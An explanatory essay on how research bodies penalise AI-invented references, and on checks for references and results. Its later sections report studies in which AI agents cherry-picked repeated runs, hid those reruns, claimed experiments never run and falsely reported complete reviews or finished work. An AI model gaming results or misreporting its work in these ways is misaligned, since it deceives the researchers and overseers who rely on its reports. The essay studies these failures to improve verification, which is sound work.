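In a notice dated 30 July 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, or that contain sections AI has substantially developed, because it does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. The policy took effect with the 25 September 2025 receipt date.

If NIH detects the AI content only after it has awarded the grant, it may refer the case to ORI "while simultaneously taking enforcement actions". The actions it lists are:

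- disallowing costs, which leaves the university to cover money it has already spent;
- withholding future awards;
- suspending all or part of the grant;
- terminating the grant.

ORI has to decide whether there was misconduct, but for the grant NIH only has to decide whether the application met its terms. A laboratory could therefore lose its grant in the second year of a project and learn in the third that ORI had found no misconduct. NIH does not promise in the notice to restore the grant if that happens.

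The NIH rule penalizes AI authorship, whether or not the text contains an error. An applicant who lets a chatbot write the background section breaks the rule even if they verify every reference. Missing one invented reference that a formatting tool introduced does not break the rule if the applicant wrote the whole application, although NIH might still pursue the reference as possible fabrication.

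NIH's *Apply Responsibly* allows applicants to use AI in limited ways to reduce administrative burden. Neither it nor the July notice explains where limited help ends and substantial development begins. NIH says it will use the latest technology to detect AI-generated content, but a detector's output is a weak basis for ending a grant. ORI does not want such output to be the sole basis for a misconduct finding, but the July notice sets no such limit on grant actions.

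NIH adopted the policy because some principal investigators, the scientists who lead a project, had used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in one round. It therefore also limited every principal investigator to six applications a year, a number that only 1.3 per cent of applicants exceeded in 2024. The cap reduces volume without anyone having to prove how an application was written.

| | arXiv ban | NIH grant action | Misconduct finding |
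|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | AI substantially developed the application or a section of it | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism (in Norway, also other serious breaches) |
| Fault required | None beyond the failure to check | None stated | At least recklessness in the United States, or gross negligence in Denmark and Norway |
| Who bears it | Usually every author | The university and everyone the grant pays | The individual researcher |
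| Main effect | No posting for a year | Loss of funds | A formal finding, which can end a career |

### Rejection by a conference

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, and the simplest penalty a conference can impose is to reject a paper. Researchers whose paper is rejected lose its place at the conference and several months, but they can submit their next paper as usual, so a co-author who did nothing wrong suffers much less than under a ban.

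The January 2026 blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) criticises a group of prominent researchers for implying that invented references do not necessarily affect a paper's validity. The researchers are right about results, since an experiment's measurements stay the same whatever the paper's introduction cites. The post objects because of incentives. It argues that machine-learning researchers understand language models' errors better than most people do, so those who don't check their references probably don't treat accuracy as a priority, and tolerating invented references tempts them to keep taking chances.

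### A speeding ticket or a ban

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Times Higher Education that an invented reference is like driving "3mph above the speed limit". It deserves a ticket, he said, but "it shouldn't mean the death penalty". He agrees that people should think less of authors who include one. When he defended this view on X, critics called him a fraud, and one suggested that someone should review his tenure.

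A speeding ticket is itself a strict penalty, since the police don't have to prove that the driver meant to speed. Miller's comparison is therefore about the size of the penalty and gives no reason to require proof of fault. A month's ban for a first invented reference, or a warning followed by a ban, would be consistent with it. An American appeals court did roughly this when it suspended two lawyers for six months after they had repeatedly filed briefs that cited invented cases.

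Miller's strongest point concerns papers with many authors, where drafts go back and forth, errors creep in, and some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he also asked on X what an author should do about a source in a language that only a co-author reads. That is easy to answer for invented references, because anyone can look up a title without being able to read the work. But his point about time has some force, since it makes little sense for five people to search for the same 40 titles.

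Miller is less convincing on harm. He thinks invented references are so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature, and that citing a real work for something it does not say is much worse. The comparison is probably right for a careful reader, but invented titles tend to look relevant, and some now have entries in Google Scholar.

Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, objects to a permanent penalty for "a one time sloppiness". He considers false citations more serious than a leftover prompt, which a copying error can leave in the supplement to a long and otherwise good paper. According to Sigurðsson's account of reinstatement, the peer-review condition usually ends, which partly answers the objection. Ambrogioni's distinction still seems sound, since a leftover prompt misleads nobody about the evidence, but arXiv announced the same one-year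 penalty for both.

David Sanders, the Purdue biologist, thinks invented references, even unintentional ones, justify publishing bans and retractions. In his view, readers can no longer trust the article even if its major conclusions are unaffected. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has reported suspect papers in education journals, calls a one-year ban "an absolute minimum". He thinks such references usually mean that an AI tool wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise hard to prove.

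Dietterich makes the same inference when he asks what else authors are not checking. The inference is strong when a third of a paper's references are false, but much weaker for the typical affected paper, which has only one or two false references. Those are a reason to inspect the paper more closely, but a year's ban treats them as if that inspection had already found other problems.

Some supporters defend the ban for other reasons. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it as a measure against paper mills, companies that sell manuscripts and places on author lists, and notes that legitimate authors can appeal. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* he has informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If that is right, a few bans could remove a lot of it. But Zhao and colleagues found that many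 papers by small and inexperienced teams each contained a few invented references, which suggests that a ban aimed at paper mills may mostly reach people who made one mistake.

### Deterrence

Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv already penalised breaches of its code but had no standard sanction for careless AI use until recently, and that it is now publicising the sanctions to deter such use. How well that works depends on the chance of a ban as well as its length. Suppose a researcher takes 40 references from a tool that invents one in 100, and checks none. The chance that the list contains an invention is 33 per cent. If arXiv bans the authors of one affected paper in 100, the expected ban from skipping the check is

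0.33 × 0.01 × 365 ≈ 1.2 days.

If one in five such papers leads to a ban, the figure is 24 days. Checking the list takes about 80 minutes. A computer scientist who posts every month might well find the check worthwhile even at the lower figure, while someone who posts once in three years would lose little from a ban.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that the threat will be credible. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of affected manuscripts reach arXiv each year, and that authors have little reason to change if the archive acts on only a few. Zhao and colleagues' monthly figures stop in August 2025, so they can't show whether the ban has had any effect.

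A misconduct finding is a heavier penalty than a ban, but it is so rare that careless authors have little to fear from a fault-based system. Neither penalty deters people who don't know that chatbots invent references, although a widely reported ban may teach them. Such a ban also makes it harder for researchers to plead ignorance later, because an American committee that has to prove a researcher knew of the risk can ask whether they had heard of the ban.

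### The cost of proof

A fault-based case needs drafts, emails, interviews and months of work, while arXiv's ban needs only a moderator's search that fails to find the cited work. Even so, enforcing the ban on many papers is a lot of work. arXiv has nearly 300 volunteer moderators who handle about 1,000 manuscripts a day, according to 澎湃新闻, and Avasthi (2026) reports that its 40,363 submissions in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Richardson expects appeals to add considerably to this load. If arXiv acted on 2,000 papers a year with four authors each, and one author in ten appealed, it would have 800 appeals to decide.

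Software can reduce the searching, but people still have to do some of it. Of the 100 publications with the worst software scores in the *Nature* audit, 22 were false alarms. If arXiv banned authors on such a score alone, it would punish many people whose sources are real but appear in obscure journals. Dietterich says arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models but is far from deploying them. Sigurðsson adds that such tools soon go out of date, because AI changes and users adapt.

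Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited every submitter to two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the total, so an author whose manuscript fails moderation over its references loses half a month's allowance without being accused of misconduct. The limit also affects honest authors. In October nearly 4,000 papers were waiting for release, and Sigurðsson admitted that the limit had slowed some good ones. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit.

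### Fairness to co-authors

A joint ban prevents co-authors from escaping the penalty by blaming each other, but it will sometimes punish the innocent. How much this matters depends on the penalty. A year away from arXiv is an inconvenience for a tenured professor with journals willing to publish. A doctoral student about to look for a job could lose much more, because, as Richardson notes, a complete paper on arXiv can itself confer status in computer science and AI.

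Losing access to an archive is not a finding about someone's honesty, and arXiv's code does not make it one. Employers who ask applicants about bans may still treat it as one. Universities could limit the damage by treating a ban only as a reason to ask questions.

NIH's grant actions can also harm people who had no part in the application. If NIH terminates a grant because a chatbot wrote part of it, technicians and postdoctoral researchers who joined after the award can lose their jobs.

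### The incentive to admit an error

An author who finds an invented reference in a preprint already on arXiv and openly corrects it risks a ban for themselves and every coauthor, but would probably face no penalty for staying silent. Dietterich's announcement offers no leniency to authors who report themselves. arXiv could reduce this incentive to stay silent by exempting anyone who corrects a paper before somebody else complains. Paper mills would gain little from this because they don't reread the papers they produce.

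A fault-based system gives authors a better reason to be candid, because evidence that an error was honest is a defence. But admitting to chatbot use also makes recklessness easier to prove.

Penalties for retractions create the same problem for institutions. India's main research funder, the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, will soon require applicants to declare their retractions from the past five years, with reasons, and the national university ranking will mark down institutions with many retractions. Achal Agrawal of India Research Watch, who lobbied for the declaration, accepts that such measures may sometimes be unfair but thinks they are necessary while institutions reward quantity. Sholto David, who has exposed altered images in cancer research, finds arXiv's ban reasonable at first glance but warns in Times Higher Education that penalties for retractions could discourage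 universities from retracting their own bad research. India's requirement to state reasons helps a little, because a panel can then distinguish an author who asked for a retraction from one whose journal forced it.

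## What checks AI-assisted research should carry

arXiv, a journal or a misconduct committee is unlikely to penalize authors for invented references if they look up every reference before submitting. But someone has to do that checking, and AI tools can invent more than references.

The most complete official list of duties is the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science's *Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2026), which replaced the 2014 edition. The Code is not legally binding, but universities can treat a breach of it as a questionable research practice. The agency's *Endorsement of the Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2026) names two large funders, Independent Research Fund Denmark and the Danish National Research Foundation, among the bodies that have adopted it. In the United States, NIH and ORI staff described some of the same duties in their May 2026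 notice.

| | Danish Code | NIH and ORI staff |
|---|---|---|
| References | Give appropriate and accurate references | Cite appropriately and confirm that information is accurate |
| Disclosure | Declare AI use in communication and publication | Describe the tools and their use in applications, manuscripts and presentations |
| Records | Keep logbooks or similar records so that others can re-examine the work | Describe methods so that others can reproduce the work |
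| Co-authors | All are responsible, but each according to their role | No advice |
| Institutions | Train staff and students | Researchers should consult institutional policies |

### Authors

Looking up a reference means finding the work itself, or the publisher's record of it, and comparing the title, authors, year and journal. A working DOI, the permanent link that publishers give an article, is not enough, because a tool can attach a real DOI to the wrong title. A Google Scholar entry is not enough either, since some exist only because other papers cite the work.

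References should also be checked last, after all other edits. Maxim Topaz's AI polishing tool added an invented source to a text he thought was finished, and copy-editors and co-authors change reference lists too. Under the Danish Code, all authors should approve any change to a manuscript after submission, which would sensibly include a changed reference.

Checking that a work supports the sentence citing it takes longer than checking that the work exists, and authors often failed to do it before chatbots existed. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older meta-analysis that found errors in 25.4 per cent of quotations in medical journals.

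Liu and colleagues taught a strict routine to 18 health professionals in Taiwan over two days in December 2025:

1. Participants uploaded papers to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and used no other tool to produce citations.
2. With its help they broke each paper into statements of at most 25 words, and tagged each one with author, year, page and function, such as "finding" or "limitation".
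3. They compared the statements with the original PDF, to confirm that the source existed and supported the claim.
4. They discarded any statement that failed, instead of editing it.

The last step matters most because an author who repairs a failed reference is looking for a real work to support a sentence that a chatbot wrote, which the Norwegian commission's criterion would allow. Discarding the statement removes the unsupported claim along with the source.

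All 18 participants finished the workshop and said they would recommend it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the routine reduces errors, and they did not record how many statements participants threw out. That number would have shown how often a tool confined to real documents still misreports them.

Few authors will read every reference closely, and they don't need to. In a paper with 40 references, the findings might depend on ten. Reading those ten for half an hour each takes five hours, and finding the supporting passage in each of the other 30, at five minutes each, takes another two and a half. The total is about one working day, which is not much for a paper that took a year.

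On disclosure, the Danish Code's clause on AI covers only communication and publication, whereas NIH also wants researchers to describe AI use in the research itself and in data analysis. A Danish researcher whose AI assistant filled in missing values would have to disclose that under the Code's general requirement of openness about methods and data. The Code refers readers to other guidelines for details because AI changes too fast for a printed code to keep up. The Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science currently lists three: the 2023 European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, the European Union's 2025 living guidelines on generative AI in research, and UNESCO's 2023 guidance.

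A disclosure that a chatbot suggested 12 of a paper's 48 references, and that a named author opened all 12, would help an editor much more than a note that the authors "used ChatGPT to improve the language." Readers would know where errors are most likely, and they could check the named author's statement.

Records make that test possible. Under the Danish Code, researchers should document their work so that others can re-examine it and, where relevant, reproduce it. For AI use, that means saving the chat, the tool's name and version, the date, and the drafts from before and after the tool was used. Researchers can't count on recreating a chat later, because a model may answer the same question differently and companies keep replacing their models. The researchers in the Norwegian case could only guess how six invented references had got into their articles, and saved drafts might have settled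 it. Record-keeping is harder for researchers who paste interviews into a chatbot, because under the Code they should also delete personal data once the purpose for keeping it has ended.

The Code's definitions also bear on the dispute over whether references are data. "Primary material" includes texts and literature that form the basis of the research, and "data" are detailed records of that material. A reviewer's table of included studies is therefore data that the reviewer should preserve. The definitions give the Danish Board less support when the references are in an introduction, because background reading is not obviously the basis of the research.

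### Supervisors and project leaders

The Norwegian commission thought that authors who want to divide responsibility should document the division, and the Danish Code advises them to settle roles early. The Code also weighs each author's responsibility by expertise, seniority and any supervisory role, so an agreement can't reduce a professor's duty to that of a student. An agreement can still make sure that somebody does each check.

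General university rules may not achieve that. In the Norwegian case, the institution's PhD regulations, quoted by Granskingsutvalget, require supervisors to discuss the thesis's structure, language and documentation with the candidate, help them find their way in the literature, and give guidance on research ethics. A supervisor could do all of this conscientiously without looking up any references.

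A short agreement for an article with four authors and 48 references, 12 of them suggested by a chatbot, might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Look up all 48 references in the final version | First author | Dated list with links |
| Find the supporting passage in the 12 works the chatbot suggested | Co-author who did not write the text | Page numbers |
| Read the works that the findings depend on | First author and supervisor, half each | Notes |
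| Rerun the analysis from the raw data | Statistician | Log of the run |
| Compare reference lists before and after each language edit | Corresponding author | File showing the changes |

A co-author who did not write the text is more likely to notice that a cited source does not fit it. If co-authors divide the checks by expertise, a statistician is not responsible for checking titles in a field they don't know, and can show afterwards what they did check.

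An agreement also removes a reason that the American rules give supervisors not to ask about AI use. A supervisor who asks whether a student uses a chatbot for references learns of a risk, and is then easier to find reckless than one who never asked. If the question is on a form completed at the start of every project, supervisors can't avoid asking it.

### Journals

Reference-screening software compares a paper's reference list with databases of published works. A typical program splits each entry into author, title, year, journal and DOI. It then looks up the DOI, searches for the title, and scores how closely the entry matches the nearest record. It flags entries that score below a threshold. Some programs, such as the one *Nature* used for its audit, also score how closely the errors resemble those AI models make.

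A strict threshold catches a title in which a model has changed two words, but it also flags an author's slip of the same size. Real works can fail to match too, if the software misreads a PDF or the databases leave them out, as they often do with books, reports and archival sources. Zhao and colleagues' first database search missed 4.9 per cent of references. At that rate, a paper with 40 references would have about two that need a closer look.

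Screening also misses invented references that have acquired database entries, and real articles that a chatbot has misdescribed. Authors who run the same software before submitting can replace the references it flags with real works on the same subject, and the chatbot's claims will then pass screening.

Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when few papers have invented references. The example below assumes that one paper in 277 has one, as Topaz's team found for early 2026. It also assumes that the screen catches 95 per cent of those papers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones.

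| | Papers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an invented reference | 36 | 34 |
| Without one | 9,964 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 134 |

Only about one flag in four is correct. An editor who accused every flagged author would wrongly accuse 100 people or teams, correctly accuse 34, and miss two. The assumed false-positive rate of 1 per cent is also optimistic. If each paper has 40 references, the software can wrongly flag only about one real reference in 4,000 to achieve that rate. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag nearly 400 sound papers instead of 100.

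Flags from the same screen would be far more reliable where fake references are common. If a quarter of 100 submissions had them, as at the *Review of International Political Economy* in January 2026, the screen would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag about one. A journal therefore needs a rough estimate of its own rate of fake references to judge how reliable a flag is.

In either case a flag should start a check. At ten minutes per paper, someone can search for the flagged references in all 134 papers in about 22 hours. Some cases will remain unclear, as they did in *Nature*'s audit, and the editor can then ask the authors for a copy of the cited work or a scan of its title page. An author who has cited an obscure local report can usually supply one, so an editor has little reason to write to a university unless the author fails to do so.

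Journals should also notify the people whose names appear in invented references. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars, then wrote to tell them. One of the six, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard University, said she suspects that most such citations are never discovered. Writing such a letter takes little effort, and the scholars can then look for the same reference elsewhere, since authors copy reference lists from one another.

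### Institutions

The Danish Code makes institutions responsible for training everyone involved in research, including bachelor's students, supervisors, guest researchers and technical staff. Practice in checking sources, like the Taiwanese workshop, is probably more useful than a lecture on the risks of AI, though nobody has shown that either prevents errors.

Section 8 of Norway's Research Ethics Act also requires whoever examines a case to decide whether the institution's own systems failed. The faculty in the Norwegian case thought it might to some extent show a need to review how the institution runs supervision. But the integrity committee found no system failure, and neither did Granskingsutvalget, which saw no sign that one had caused the breach.

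Requiring proof that better training would have prevented the error is a demanding test. If a pro-rector believes that academics don't check each other's references, as the supervisor reported, the institution has plausibly contributed to the error even without that proof. The commission recommended training, which is milder than a finding but at least puts the point on record.

In the Danish grant application case, the invented references had passed a review that followed the researchers' own guidelines, so it is worth asking whether the guidelines were at fault. Norwegian law would have required someone to consider this.

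Institutions also influence how much time researchers have for checking. Morten Rosenmeier, the Copenhagen law professor, told University Post that he fears AI's efficiency will lead universities to expect more publications, and that the pressure could cause more breaches. If a university asks for a working day of source checking per paper and also for more papers, its staff will probably skip some of the checking.

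### Agents that run experiments

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents can now design experiments, run them on a computer and write the paper, so the results may be as unreliable as a chatbot's references.

The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a method for training language models. The goal was to match a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after allowing for its slower training, and that Fable's method brought no improvement.

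Both models reported better results than that. When they made no progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training. Fable's paper mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

An author can make a useless method look good by repeating runs and reporting only the best score, because scores vary by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score, even though every score is real. Owen and Bye discovered this practice by reading the transcripts, which record each step a model took and the reasoning it wrote down.

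Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found no such dishonesty. They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the research questions of two unpublished papers, then asked an author of each original paper to review the result. The agents did all the engineering. Both reviewers rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments when they read the logs and the code. The agents had dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results, and had supplied a script that reproduced everything in the paper.

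The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. Epoch's models had a score to beat, and repeating runs raises a score. The agents in the other study had an open question and could report that nothing had worked. This is only a guess, because both studies had so few runs.

Conclusions can be unsound even when the record is honest. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signals existed. Every number in the paper was correct, but Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

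Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark built with scientists from American national laboratories. They had nine agents each write follow-up papers to 15 scientific articles and submit their code and logs. They told the agents beforehand that every number had to trace to an entry in the logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, mostly because they claimed work the agent had never done, did not match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Six of the nine agents failed on all 15 papers, while GPT-6 Astra passed on 11.

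The exact proportion depends on which model grades the papers. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade the papers, including its own, and a paper failed if it failed any single item. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from a different company, which passed twice as many but ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

### Tracing a result to its source

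Checking references can't catch an invented result, because a paper can cite 60 real articles correctly and still report an experiment that nobody ran. Anyone can search for a cited work to confirm that it exists, but they can confirm a result only from traces left by the experiment or computation.

Searching the agent's files for the reported number, the obvious check for a computer experiment, works badly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 of the benchmark's papers. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. For example, if one method scores 81 per cent and another 84, and the agent reports 84 for the weaker one, a search for "84" still finds a match. In the study, checks of this kind accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

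Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also tests whether the words around a number identify the right run. When it confirmed a claim, human checkers agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it confirmed only about a quarter of all claims, and the human checkers could trace most of the rest. As with reference screening, a person should check any number the software cannot confirm, and the failure to confirm it is not evidence of misconduct.

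| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the references | Invented references | Invented results |
| Searching the files for the number | A number that no run produced | A real number from the wrong run |
| Tracing the number through the logs | Wrong runs, unreported repeats, work never done | Poor experiments, honestly reported |
| Rerunning the code | Numbers the code does not produce, lucky runs | Errors in the code itself |
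| Examining the raw data and specimens | Measurements that nobody made | Wrong conclusions from real measurements |

An agent can write a file and call it a log, so a record that the computer system makes automatically is better evidence than one the agent wrote. Rerunning code is not always enough, because programs that use random numbers usually start from a fixed value, called a seed, and the same seed can reproduce the same lucky result. Rerunning with a new seed shows whether the gain was chance. Laboratory work has no code to rerun, so a checker needs much the same evidence as a misconduct committee, such as specimens and instrument files.

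Most journals could not run all these checks on every paper, but authors can run them on the few numbers their conclusions depend on. An author who traces each number in the abstract to the run that produced it and repeats the main experiment with a new seed has tested the results that readers will remember.

Checks done by another AI agent can be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. The models left some files unread in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in 80.4 per cent of those runs the final report was misleading, because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. More than half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

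Programming agents make similar errors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3 per cent of the agents' false claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place. Checking only the test results would not have revealed the mistake.

An agent's statement that it has verified all 60 references is weak evidence that it has. Its transcript is better evidence because it shows which records the agent opened. The author can then look up a few references personally, starting with any the agent did not open.

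### When a written duty makes a lapse reckless

In an American case, a written duty to check may help to prove that the researcher knew of the risk, if they read it, but it doesn't prove that they were indifferent. Suppose a university tells its researchers that AI tools invent references, and requires them to look up every reference and confirm at submission that they have done so. Four of them then publish an invented reference that counts as data:

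- Anna looked up every reference, but a language edit changed one afterwards. She followed the rule and made at most a careless mistake.
- Ben meant to do the check, but a co-author submitted the paper early and signed the form. The rule shows that Ben should have checked, which makes him negligent.
- Clara signed the confirmation without checking anything. She had the risk in front of her at that moment and wrote something she knew was untrue, even if she believed that the references were real.
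- David signed because an AI agent reported that it had verified the whole list. An American committee would have to ask whether he knew that agents make such reports falsely.

Clara's case is the clearest example of recklessness because she signed a confirmation at submission. A policy she read a year earlier would show only that she had once known of the risk, but the confirmation shows that she had a reason to think about it just before she submitted the paper. If everyone ticks the box without reading it, the confirmation is weak evidence, so a journal would do better to ask who checked the references and on what date.

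In Denmark, a written duty matters even if the researcher never read it, because gross negligence depends on how a careful researcher would have acted, and the duty helps define that. A researcher who ignores it also loses the defence that helped the grant applicants. Clara would almost certainly be grossly negligent, and David might be too, since he relied on the same kind of tool that made the check necessary to do the checking. Ben's position would depend on whether he could reasonably assume his co-author had checked.

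Universities can also ask for too much. If a policy requires authors to read every cited work in full, nearly everyone will break it, including most careful researchers, so a committee can't infer indifference from a breach. Researchers can follow a rule that asks for a two-minute search for each reference and a full reading of only the works on which the findings depend, so breaking that rule is stronger evidence of indifference.
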